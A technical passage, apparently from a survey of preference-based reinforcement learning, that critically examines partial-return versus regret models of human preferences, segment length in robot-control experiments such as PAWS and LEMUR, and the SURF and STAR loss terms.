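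The partial-return model needed extra comparisons to do this well. Trained on the first 1,437 answers, it scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random, while the regret model scored 0.999. The researchers then collected more comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, including pairs in which one segment ended early. Removing just those pairs brought its score back down to −12.7. Without them, the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward, so the learned reward for moving can be positive, which removes the van's incentive to reach its destination. The large gap between the models therefore mostly reflects a known weakness of partial return in tasks that can end early, and is weaker evidence about how people judge segments.

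The task was also simple. The learned reward had only six weights, one for each feature of the grid, and the researchers could calculate optimal policies exactly. To fit the regret model, they had to estimate optimal values for each candidate reward, and they used 70 policies prepared in advance to do this. Finding a suitable set of policies for a walking robot would be much harder.

### Segment length under the two models

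The human study used one segment length, but the researchers varied it in simulations reported in an appendix to the same paper. They tested lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps on 30 randomly generated grids (the captions give 100), with 3 to 3,000 answers. Each segment started at a random place and consisted of random moves. As before, each model learned from answers it had generated itself, either without errors or with the random errors its formula predicts.

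For each of seven dataset sizes, the researchers ranked the segment lengths by how often each led to a near-optimal policy, then calculated the correlation between this ranking and length. A correlation of 1 means that longer was always better, and 0 means no relationship. They then tested whether the seven correlations, as a group, differed from zero. They excluded lengths 4 and 6 from these tests.

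| Preference model | Teacher's answers | Mean correlation with length | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No errors | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return | Random errors | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret | No errors | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret | Random errors | 0.47 | 0.016 |

Longer segments clearly helped the partial-return model when the answers had no errors, and helped it somewhat when they did. For the regret model, longer segments had no statistically significant effect when the answers had no errors. With errors the effect was significant, but the researchers could not see it in the plotted results and concluded that it was minor.

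The p-values are less informative than they look. With seven correlations, the lowest value this test can give is 0.016, and it means only that all seven were positive. The correlations are also not independent, since they come from the same grids.

The researchers suspect that a longer segment makes it harder to work out which steps led to the preference, but covers more transitions and more complex combinations of events. On these grids the extra coverage seems to have outweighed the harder credit assignment, even at 20 steps. However, credit assignment was easy here because the reward depended on only a few features. A neural network that can give every state its own reward has many more ways to credit the wrong step. The number of answers was also fixed, which favours longer segments.

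Length probably mattered more for partial return for two reasons. Under regret, an answer about a single step already depends on everything that could follow from it, so a longer segment adds less information. Longer random walks are also more likely to end the episode, and the partial-return model needs such endings to determine the overall level of the reward. With 20-step segments and no errors, the two models did about equally well, with partial return sometimes slightly ahead.

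### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, most systems use the wrong formula to fit people's answers, yet many of these systems work. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

Training with the usual loss assigns a number to every step so that the sums over segments explain the answers. When the answers follow regret, these numbers are the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every other action. In the earlier example, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the fitted function gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. The system then uses this function as the agent's reward.

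Mistaking the advantage for a reward does no harm if the fit is exact. An agent can then earn at most 0 in total, and only by choosing an optimal action every time, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. When transitions are deterministic, the advantage equals the true reward plus $V^*$ of the state entered, minus $V^*$ of the state left. This is potential shaping, which never changes the optimal policies.

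The mistake can even speed up training, because the agent learns immediately whether a step was good, without waiting for the consequences. On 100 grids, agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 error-free answers than from the true reward. This does not explain the similar result in the 2017 robot experiments, where the simulated teacher judged by partial return.

A fitted function is never exact, though, and equal-length comparisons don't determine its overall level. In the example, adding 1.5 to the reward for every step changes no predicted answer, but a step towards the goal is now worth 1.5 and a step away −0.5. An agent that steps forward and back gains 1 point each time, so it can get more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. If the level is too low, every loop loses points, and the agent will end the episode as soon as it can, even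 in a task where it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared agents trained on the fitted function as a reward with agents that took whichever action the function rated highest. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the total for the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which would do better, and in the other two both were near-optimal. The researchers had formed the hypothesis by studying 90 such grids, apparently the same ones, so the test is not fully independent.

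The error is harmless when the highest fitted value in every state is 0. It is also harmless when the highest fitted value is the same in every state and all episodes have the same length. Many robot benchmarks have fixed-length episodes, which may partly explain why the usual method does well on them.

For other tasks, Knox and colleagues recommend including segments that continue past the end of an episode, with every step after the end worth 0. In their tests, this moved the highest values closer to 0 but not all the way. Subtracting the highest value in each state from all of that state's values would remove the problem, but they advise against it because it could change the best policy if people actually judge by partial return.

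The same reasoning suggests a new interpretation of how developers train chatbots. The standard method fits a score to comparisons of single replies, then trains the model to maximise each reply's score, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an agent in a multi-step task should maximise later rewards too. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for later rewards, so maximising it one reply at a time is correct.

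### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to get people to compare segments the way a formula assumes, instead of looking for a formula that fits how people already compare them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways to do this with the delivery task. They displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to calculate one or the other, or changed only the wording of the question.

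The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule. In each cell, the first figure is for a control group and the second is for a group that the researchers steered towards that rule.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the scores | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Trained people in the rule | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
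| Trained people, then changed the task | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

In all four control groups, answers matched regret better than partial return, which supports the 2022 finding with new participants. The match was weakest in the first experiment, perhaps because many of its pairs started in different states. In the other three, both segments started from the same state, so people did not have to adjust for a better or worse starting position. The earlier study suggests that people make only half of that adjustment.

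Displaying the scores had a large effect, but it requires knowing the true reward, so it can only show that people are open to influence, whereas training works without that knowledge. The trained groups also answered a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so their results combine the effects of training and wording.

Training in partial return carried over to a spaceship game with different rewards, while training in regret did not. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to work out the score, and the researchers blame fatigue. Regret training also had less room to improve answers, since 73% of the control group's answers already matched regret.

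Changing the question's wording is the easiest option. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised the share of answers that matched partial return by about 10 percentage points, though about a third still did not match it. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" did not significantly change the share that matched regret. In a version of the task with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, neither of two alternative wordings significantly increased the match with the rule it was meant to encourage.

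These effects are less certain than their p-values suggest. The statistical tests treat several hundred answers as independent, although they come from nine or ten people per group. The researchers also replaced participants who failed the comprehension checks. In the main training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the final groups may have differed in more than their training.

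People can follow a rule for comparing segments without agreeing with it. Those trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those trained in regret rated theirs at 6.3.

Answers that fit the formula better usually led to better learned rewards, but training people in partial return was an exception. Their answers matched that rule much more closely, but the partial-return model learned worse rewards from them than from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attributed the poor results to a lack of comparisons in which one segment reaches the goal early. When they added 50 such pairs with simulated answers, the learned rewards improved for every group. A designer who persuades people to judge by partial return therefore still has to choose pairs that reveal the overall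 level of the reward.

### Comparing whole trajectories

In some cases it makes no difference which rule people follow. Suppose two trajectories start in the same state, both run until the task is over, and every action has a certain result. Nothing can be earned after the end, so the final state's value is 0, and the starting values cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1) = \big(V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - R(\sigma^2)\big) - \big(V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - R(\sigma^1)\big) = R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2)$$

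The two models then rank the trajectories identically and predict the same probabilities. This fits the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, in which comparisons of whole trajectories cannot reveal potential shaping. The advantage is a shaped version of the true reward, so such comparisons cannot distinguish it from the true reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons of whole trajectories to correct mistakes in a reward function written by a person. In the experiments, a simulated teacher compares trajectories by adding up the true reward. With short segments, its answers could be very different from those of a person who judges by regret. The choice between partial return and regret matters much less with whole trajectories, which is why the paper uses them.

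The equivalence fails if any of the three conditions is not met. If one robot starts ten steps from its goal and another starts four steps away, and both go straight there, their returns are −10 and −4, but both have zero regret. In a task with random outcomes, a lucky trajectory can have a higher return than one with better decisions. A time limit can also break the equivalence if people consider what the agent was about to do when the recording stopped. Even under the method, starting states may differ, because it draws each trajectory's starting state from a distribution.

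Comparing whole trajectories also makes credit assignment harder and answers nearly unanimous, as long segments do. It does not guarantee a good reward either, since the failed agents that Tien and colleagues studied had learned from comparisons of whole trajectories.

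## Segment length in robot-control experiments: PAWS, LEMUR and reward-free representations

Longer segments make it harder to work out which steps led to a preference, but how much this matters depends on how the agent uses the learned scores. Three sets of robot-control experiments from 2026 varied segment length, with different results. Shorter segments did clearly worse in the first, started well and then fell behind in the second, and did about as well as segments eight times as long in the third.

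### Labelling length and update length

Most systems use segments only for the teacher's comparisons, and the agent then learns from scores for single steps. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) also uses segments to update the policy. Segment length therefore becomes two separate settings, one for the clips the teacher labels and one for the stretches over which the system adds up scores before updating the policy.

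PAWS works offline, which means that it learns from recorded behaviour and tries nothing out during training. It fits an advantage function $A$ to the labels, on the assumption that people judge by regret. It then trains the policy $\pi$ to imitate the recorded actions, some much more strongly than others, by maximising

$$\sum_{\sigma}\sum_{(s,a)\in\sigma}\exp\left(\frac{A(\sigma)}{\eta}\right)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

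Here $A(\sigma)$ is the sum of the advantages in segment $\sigma$, so every action in a segment gets the same weight. The parameter $\eta$ sets how steeply the weight rises with this sum. On the robot-arm tasks, the researchers chose $\eta$ so that roughly 10% of the segments contributed meaningfully. A single-step update replaces $A(\sigma)$ with $A(s,a)$, which gives each action its own weight.

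Ambiguity in the labels affects the two updates differently. Suppose the fitted function could score a winning three-step segment as (1, 1, 1) or (3, 0, 0), which fit the label equally well. With $\eta = 1$, the segment update gives all three actions a weight of $e^3$, about 20, under either scoring. The single-step update gives them weights of 2.7 each under (1, 1, 1), but 20, 1 and 1 under (3, 0, 0), so the policy then learns mainly to copy the first action.

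Taranovic and colleagues tested this on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and inserts pegs. The recorded behaviour came in equal shares from four versions of one agent, saved at different stages of training. On the door-opening task, these versions succeeded 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of the time. The best version was also used to label the segments. In each pair, the preferred segment was the one whose actions that version was more likely to take. For this type of agent, the logarithm of an action's probability corresponds to the action's advantage, so the simulated preferences are based on something close to regret.

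To isolate the effect of update length, the researchers fitted an advantage function to 500 preferences over 64-step segments, then updated the policy with shorter and shorter segments. The single-step figure comes from a separate comparison with the same number of labels.

| Steps per update segment | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 78.2% | 75.8% | 69.9% | 64.3% | 63% |

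Imitating all the recorded actions equally, without the labels, gave 57.3%. Using the same labels raised this by about 21 percentage points with 64-step updates but only 7 with 8-step updates. With 50 preferences instead of 500, single-step updates reached 44%, slightly worse than the 46% from ignoring the labels, while segment updates reached 52%.

The researchers also checked whether the policies agreed with the expert about individual actions. For 1,000 segments per task, they ranked the recorded actions by how likely the expert was to take them, and again by how likely the learned policy was to take them. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.22 after segment updates and 0.05 after single-step updates, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Taranovic and colleagues interpret the higher correlation after segment updates as better credit assignment, but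 0.22 is weak. On one task, sweeping an object into a hole, the correlation after segment updates was 0.00, yet the policy succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 63% after single-step updates. Segment updates therefore seem to work partly by making accurate credit assignment less necessary.

### Why short updates did worse

The proposed cause is that the function is trained on labels to rank sums over 64 steps, but a single-step update relies on its scores for individual steps, which the labels barely constrain.

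The results in the table reflect two problems. Scores for individual steps are unreliable, and eight-step segments are an unfamiliar kind of input for the function, a Transformer, which processes all the steps of a segment together. The researchers also ran the single-step comparison with a simpler network that always processes one step at a time, so no segment length is unfamiliar to it. Its success rate still fell from 78% to 67%, compared with 78% to 63% for the Transformer. Unreliable scores for individual steps therefore probably account for most of the loss.

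Long updates also suited the data, because each segment came from a single version of the agent. The level of skill hardly changed within a segment, so a sum over 64 steps distinguishes a skilled version from an unskilled one well. If the errors in the single-step scores are independent, an average over 8 steps is about 2.8 times as noisy as an average over 64. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that single-step weights would probably do better if good and bad actions alternated at random. One weight per segment would also work poorly on data from an operator who fumbles a grasp and then recovers, since the policy would copy the fumble as strongly as the recovery.

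A second experiment varied the length of the labelled segments. The researchers took 1,000 segments and increased the number of pairs as the segments got shorter, from 10,000 pairs at 64 steps to 20,000 at 32. The teacher views 1.28 million steps in both cases, so the viewing budget is fixed, as in the proofs for SP3O. With segment updates, success stayed fairly stable across lengths. With single-step updates, it dropped sharply as the labelled segments grew from 1 step to about 16, and stayed low beyond that. The two kinds of update are identical at a length of 1.

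Single-step labels worked well here, although they had done badly in the 2017 experiments and in PEBBLE. One reason is that shorter segments came with more labels. Another is that the teacher's labels are based on advantage, which takes later consequences into account even for a single step.

### Shorter clips with the same number of queries

The segment-length test in *LEMUR* instead fixes the number of queries. The method fits a separate reward model for each teacher and trains six policies, each weighting the teachers' rewards differently, so that users can pick the compromise they prefer. Like PEBBLE, it starts with unrewarded exploration and recalculates stored rewards whenever the reward models change. The test used a simulated running robot and two simulated teachers, one favouring speed and the other low effort, with five runs per length.

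Agents trained on 35-step or single-step segments learned faster at first but levelled off by about 200,000 steps of training. Agents trained on 50-step segments then overtook them and kept improving. The paper shows the drop in performance with single-step segments only as a learning curve, without a final score. The drop was presumably moderate, since the paper describes performance as maintained with shorter segments. An earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern from a single run at each of the two shorter lengths.

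The stated budget is 300 queries per teacher, but the method's standard settings for this robot are 300 queries per session and 3,900 in total. The test may therefore have used more labels than stated.

The researchers credit the extra context in longer segments, as Lee and colleagues did for PEBBLE, but the fiftyfold difference in the amount of labelled behaviour is a more likely reason. That difference could also explain why the curves cross. A single-step label identifies exactly which step was better, which helps the agent learn quickly at first, but a few hundred such labels may not cover the situations that a faster agent reaches later.

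*LEMUR* also compares choosing queries at random with picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Uncertainty-based choice was consistently but only slightly better, and the researchers conclude that how much behaviour a query covers matters significantly more than which segments it shows. However, the two changes differed greatly in size, because going from 50 steps to 1 removes 98% of the labelled behaviour, whereas the selection method only changes which pairs are picked from the same pool. The pool was also narrow. All the queries came from the initial exploration phase, so neither method could pick the agent's recent behaviour, which Hu and colleagues had found very useful in their experiments with PEBBLE.

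### When most of the learning happens before the labels

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also fixed the number of queries, at 2,000 pairs, but found little effect of length. Their method does most of its learning before it uses any labels. From five million recorded steps without rewards, it learns two sets of vectors:

- $B(s)$ describes a state $s$, with 100 numbers in the case of the two-legged Walker.
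- $F(s,a,z)$ describes what follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, for an agent pursuing the task that the vector $z$ stands for. The product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ estimates how often the agent will later visit state $s'$, with distant visits counting for less.

If a reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $B(s)$, some vector $z$ represents it, and $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ gives the long-run value of each action. The labels then only have to identify $z$. The predicted probability of a preference is

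$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(z^\top \bar B(\sigma^1)\right)}{\exp\left(z^\top \bar B(\sigma^1)\right)+\exp\left(z^\top \bar B(\sigma^2)\right)}$$

where $\bar B(\sigma)$ is the average of $B(s)$ over the segment. The full method also uses the labels to fine-tune the vectors. Because the formula uses an average and not a sum, its predictions don't become more extreme as segments get longer.

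A simulated teacher compared partial returns and declared a tie when they differed by less than a threshold proportional to segment length. The table gives the true return on four Walker tasks, averaged over five runs for 200-step segments and three runs for the others.

| Task | 200 steps | 100 steps | 50 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 961.5 | 950.5 | 936.5 | 873.5 |
| Standing | 980.3 | 982.4 | 987.0 | 977.5 |
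| Running | 503.7 | 497.2 | 491.4 | 495.0 |
| Flipping | 606.0 | 805.9 | 664.8 | 758.1 |
| Average | 762.9 | 809.0 | 769.9 | 776.0 |

Yang and colleagues expected longer segments to do better, but concluded that their method is relatively insensitive to length. The averages combine two opposite changes. Walking got steadily worse as the segments shrank, while flipping varied with no clear pattern and scored lowest at 200 steps. Without flipping, the average falls from 815 at 200 steps to 782 at 25. Elsewhere, the paper reports 794.5 for what appears to be the same 200-step setting, 32 points above the figure in the table. The results rule out a large effect of length on these tasks, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

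The method also had more labels than it needed. On the four-legged Quadruped, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. Making each label less informative should therefore do little harm, though segment length might matter more with only 50 or 100 pairs.

### Testing the explanation from repetitive gaits

Yang and colleagues suggest that segment length made little difference because walking robots repeat the same movements. A short clip of a steady gait shows almost everything that a long one does. If so, short segments should do more harm on tasks with distinct stages, such as reaching for a handle and then pulling it.

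The Walker results only partly fit this explanation. Walking is highly repetitive, yet 25-step segments hurt performance more on this task than on any other. The paper's discussion of the training curves also suggests that Walker tasks benefit from longer context, which conflicts with its main explanation. Perhaps 25 steps cover too little of a slow stride, but nobody tested this.

A maze task gives some indirect support. In PointMass, a point has to travel through four rooms to a goal, and Yang and colleagues attribute some of its weak results to 25-step segments that are too fragmented to show a direction. They tested the maze and three simulated robots (Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah) in two set-ups with 2,000 pairs each. One used 200-step segments, and the other drew every pair from a pool of 400 segments of 25 steps. Average scores in the second set-up were 12% lower on PointMass, 8%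 lower on Walker and 2% lower on Quadruped, but 4% higher on the running Cheetah. PointMass had the largest drop, which fits the explanation. But its scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 268 on one goal, and the smaller pool, rather than the shorter segments, may have caused the drop.

The effect of the pool is easier to see on Walker, where the average was 776 with 25-step segments in the length test and 699 with 25-step segments from the pool of 400. If the length test drew fresh segments for its pairs, reusing a few hundred segments lowered the average more than shortening segments from 200 steps to 25 did.

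The other two studies also give the explanation little support. The robot in *LEMUR* has a repetitive gait too, so under this explanation 35 steps should have been nearly as good as 50, but the 35-step agents also levelled off early. The poor result at length 1 does fit the explanation, since a single step cannot show a gait.

In PAWS, success on the arm tasks fell as the update segments shrank. These tasks have distinct stages, but the drop doesn't show that they need longer labelled segments, because the teacher labelled 64-step segments in every case and the labels contained the same information. When Taranovic and colleagues shortened the labelled segments instead, segment updates remained fairly stable, even though the tasks aren't repetitive. They varied the length only on the arm tasks. A similar experiment on the four walking and running robots they also tested would have been a useful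 check.

### Differences in design

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can account for their results.

| Experiment | Tasks | Held fixed | Learned from the labels | Effect of shorter segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, update length | Ten robot-arm tasks | The labels | Advantage of each action | Steadily worse |
| PAWS, labelling length | Ten robot-arm tasks | Steps viewed | Advantage of each action | Little change with segment updates, better with single-step updates |
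| *LEMUR* | One running robot | Number of queries | One reward model per teacher | Faster start, lower final return |
| Yang and colleagues | Four Walker tasks | Number of queries | A task vector, plus fine-tuning | Little change on average, worse for walking |

The effect of segment length probably depends a great deal on what must be learned from the labels. A reward model trained from scratch must learn from the labelled clips which features of a state to reward, so it needs to see many different states. The vectors that Yang and colleagues use already describe the states and what follows from them, so the labels are needed mainly to identify which direction is good. This would explain why shortening the clips did little harm in their experiment when the number of queries stayed the same, although no study compared the two kinds of learning on the same task.

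All these length tests also used simulated teachers, which add up scores as accurately over 1 step as over 200. Taranovic and colleagues note that a single step gives people too little context to judge reliably, while a long clip requires them to remember and weigh many events. Learning from human labels might therefore work best with intermediate lengths, even where length makes no difference with simulated labels.

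People's preferences can differ widely from a simulated teacher's. Yang and colleagues used human labels from an earlier study, in which people compared 100-step clips of a robot hand turning a pen. The labels contradicted the benchmark's reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues treat these disagreements as noise, but random guessing would produce disagreement about 50% of the time. People may have been judging by something other than the reward, which is sparse in this task and may be a poor guide to which of two clips looks better.

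## SURF and STAR: weighting the extra terms in the reward loss

A PEBBLE agent stores far more behaviour than the teacher judges. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) has the reward model label some of the pairs that the teacher has not seen, and adds those labels to the loss with a weight λ. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead adds terms that restrain the reward model's confidence and the agent's optimism. Both methods build on PEBBLE, and both papers vary the weights of their extra terms.

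### Labels made by the reward model

SURF minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\text{labelled}}\big[\ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[\mathbf 1(\hat p>\tau)\;\ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\hat y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss for one pair and $y$ is the teacher's answer. For an unlabelled pair, $\hat y$ is the answer the reward model considers more likely, and $\hat p$ is the probability it gives that answer. The term $\mathbf 1(\hat p>\tau)$ is 1 if this probability exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so SURF ignores pairs on which the reward model is unsure.

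The standard settings are λ = 1 and μ = 4, where μ is the number of unlabelled pairs for every labelled pair in a training batch. The threshold is 0.999 for three tasks (Cheetah, opening a window, and sweeping an object into a hole) and 0.99 for the others.

SURF also crops the segments. The teacher compares two 60-step segments. Each time the system trains on that pair, it cuts both segments to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, and picks a random starting point for each separately. The label stays the same, on the assumption that a slight shift would rarely change which segment a person prefers. One answer from the teacher can produce 1,441 slightly different training pairs.

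Cropping also affects credit assignment. If the reward model attributes a win entirely to the first step, most crops leave that step out, so training pushes the model to spread the reward over the other steps. This suits a steady gait but not a task where one moment decides the outcome. If a robot drops an object on the last of 60 steps, a 45-step crop misses the drop in 15 of 16 cases, and the label then penalizes the steps before it.

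### How strongly the extra labels pull

The more a label contradicts the reward model's current prediction, the more it affects the model. If the model gives a label probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two partial returns has magnitude $1-p$. This magnitude is 0.5 for a teacher's label on a pair where the model gives both answers equal probability. A machine-made label counts only if its probability exceeds $\tau$, so its gradient magnitude is always below $1-\tau$.

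| Threshold τ | Gap in partial return needed | Largest pull of an accepted pair | Accepted pairs that match one teacher's answer on an even pair (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.97 | 3.5 | 0.03 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 500 |

Raising τ lets fewer pairs through and also weakens each one. Halving λ doubles the numbers in the last column.

Even with λ fixed, the balance between the machine-made labels and the teacher's labels can reverse during training. The total pull of the machine-made labels is λ times the share of pairs accepted times their average pull. Suppose λ = 1 and half of the unlabelled pairs are accepted, with an average pull of 0.005. The total is then 0.0025. Early in training, the teacher's labels might have an average pull of 0.3, which is 120 times as strong. Once the reward model has fitted those labels closely, their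 average pull might drop to 0.001, and the machine-made labels would then pull 2.5 times as hard as the teacher's.

The ratio μ does not appear in the formula because the second term is an average. Using more unlabelled pairs per batch makes that term less noisy but not larger, unless the code sums the losses instead of averaging them.

Cropping increases the pull of the machine-made labels, because SURF chooses each label from the full segments but trains on the crops. If a gap of 4.6 is spread evenly over 60 steps, cropping to 45 steps reduces it to 3.4 and raises the pull from 0.01 to about 0.03.

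### How a confident error can reinforce itself

The threshold tests whether the reward model is confident, but a confident model can still be wrong. Suppose that in the first ten comparisons of a walking robot, the faster robot also happens to lean forward, and the reward model learns to reward leaning. It may then predict with high confidence that a human would prefer a robot that is toppling over. SURF then trains the model on that prediction, which makes it more confident in the mistake.

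A teacher's label on such a pair would correct the error quickly, because its pull would be about 0.99, as much as a hundred accepted pairs at τ = 0.99. But SURF chooses its queries by ensemble disagreement. If all three reward models have learned to reward leaning, their predictions for the toppling robot will agree, and SURF is unlikely to query the teacher about it.

Collecting more unlabelled pairs does not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses language models that learn from the majority vote of their own answers. Its error bound includes a term for the mismatch between machine-made and true preferences, which may not shrink with more samples if the errors are systematic. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025), also about language models, proves that a good threshold exists,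 but only if the model already separates good responses from bad ones by a sufficient margin, which a reward model fitted to ten labels may not do. *LEASE* (2024) accepts a pair only if the prediction is both confident and low in uncertainty. But if the uncertainty estimate comes from several models fitted to the same labels, it will miss the errors they share.

*STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem with clips that differ in one fatal step, such as two cars that drive identically until one hits a pedestrian. A partly trained reward model tends to rate the clips as equal, and training on that rating makes the difference harder to learn. SURF's threshold rejects such close pairs, which avoids the harm but limits the machine-made labels to easy comparisons.

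Kang and colleagues added four self-labelling or similar methods to PEBBLE, with three runs each. All four helped on Walker and Quadruped. Three of them also train the reward model to make the same prediction after a slight random rescaling of the states. These three did poorly on the robot-arm tasks, where small differences matter more. Adding a loss term that pushes the model towards confident predictions improved results on the arm tasks but worsened them on the walking robots.

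### What SURF's experiments found

With 400 queries, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward at opening a window, a task for which PEBBLE had needed 2,500. SURF also beat PEBBLE on Walker with 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries, with the largest gains at 50 and 100. On Walker with 100 queries, the machine-made labels and the cropping each improved PEBBLE, and combining them worked best. Park and colleagues found the same pattern on the window task and on hammering a nail with 10,000 queries. The paper reports these results as learning curves averaged over five runs.

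A small part of the gain may come from labelling more behaviour. The listed segment length is 50 steps for PEBBLE and 60 for SURF before cropping, so each SURF answer covers 20% more steps.

The researchers also varied four settings, all on Walker with 100 queries.

| Setting | Values tried | Standard value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weight λ | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 1 | More to gain from tuning than with τ or μ |
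| Threshold τ | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.999 | 0.99 | Little change, but worse at 0.95 |
| Unlabelled ratio μ | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 4 | Little change, slightly worse at 7 |
| Crop length, steps either side of the middle | 2, 5, 10, 20 | 5 | Always better than PEBBLE, slightly worse at 20 than at 10 |

The results therefore varied with λ. Park and colleagues kept λ = 1 for simplicity and say that more tuning would improve the method further. The drop at τ = 0.95 fits the arithmetic above, since pairs are accepted at lower confidence and each can affect the reward model five times as strongly as at 0.99.

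Some settings also differed between tasks. The threshold had two values, and the system drew 100 unlabelled pairs for each of the teacher's labels when the budget was below 1,000 queries and 10 otherwise. In the experiments with camera images, λ was 1 for Cheetah and 0.1 for the other robots, μ was 1, and the crop lengths varied. Researchers cannot tell from a sweep on one task at one budget which of these values a new task needs. They can find out by comparing true returns, but someone who relies on human labels has no true reward to check against.

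### STAR's two regularizers

STAR softens the teacher's answers with label smoothing before fitting the reward model:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon\,(1-y)$$

The standard ε is 0.05. With hard answers, a wider gap between the two partial returns always lowers the loss, so the reward model can become ever more confident. With softened answers, the loss is lowest when the gap is exactly

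$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

which is 2.9 for ε = 0.05. Softening is equivalent to adding a copy of the preference loss with every answer reversed, at a weight of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The standard setting therefore corresponds to a loss weight of about 0.05.

Bai and colleagues call this preference margin regularization. Lee and colleagues found that smoothing of the same strength helped only marginally against wrong labels. In STAR's main experiments, however, all the labels are correct, and the risk is that a network trained on only 100 of them becomes overconfident, a problem smoothing is better suited to.

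SURF and STAR push the reward model's confidence in opposite directions. SURF trains the model to become even more certain about pairs whose predicted probability is already above 0.99. A pair that fits STAR's target exactly has a predicted probability of 0.95, which is too low to pass SURF's filter.

STAR's other term acts on the policy. The agent learns an estimate $Q_\theta(s,a)$ of each action's long-run value and favours the actions with the highest estimates. For actions it has rarely tried, some estimates are too high by chance, and choosing the highest ones favours those errors. STAR therefore trains a more cautious estimate, $Q_\xi$, using only actions in the replay buffer. This gives a reference policy $\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp(Q_\xi(s,a))$, and the agent maximises

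$$\mathbb E\Big[Q_\theta(s,\pi(s)) - \eta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy is from the reference policy and η is the weight of the penalty. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would reward the agent for moving away from the reference policy and is evidently a slip.) For small finite tasks, Bai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the cautious estimate never exceeds the usual one. Both estimates use the learned reward, however, so caution does not correct a reward that is wrong in familiar situations.

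The researchers removed each term in turn. The first row gives the true return and the others give success rates.

| Task | Neither term | Softened answers only | Policy term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Opening a window | 10.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 41.6% | 51.4% | 59.7% | 81.2% |

On the sweeping task, the two terms add 10 and 18 percentage points separately and 40 together. On the window task, they add 31 and 40 separately and 55 together. Including one term therefore makes the other more helpful on the sweeping task and less helpful on the window task.

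Even an ε of 0.01 noticeably improved performance, while very large values made it worse. Tasks with 1,000 or 4,000 labels did best with a smaller ε than tasks with 100. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because more labels leave less overfitting to prevent. An earlier preprint of the method, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), reports a similar pattern but relates it to task difficulty. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because the harder tasks also had more labels.

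### STAR's reported gains

The main online comparison covers three simulated robots and three robot-arm tasks, with 100 to 4,000 queries and five runs per task. Scores are relative to SAC trained on the true reward. MRN is another method built on PEBBLE.

| Method | Walking and running robots | Robot arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
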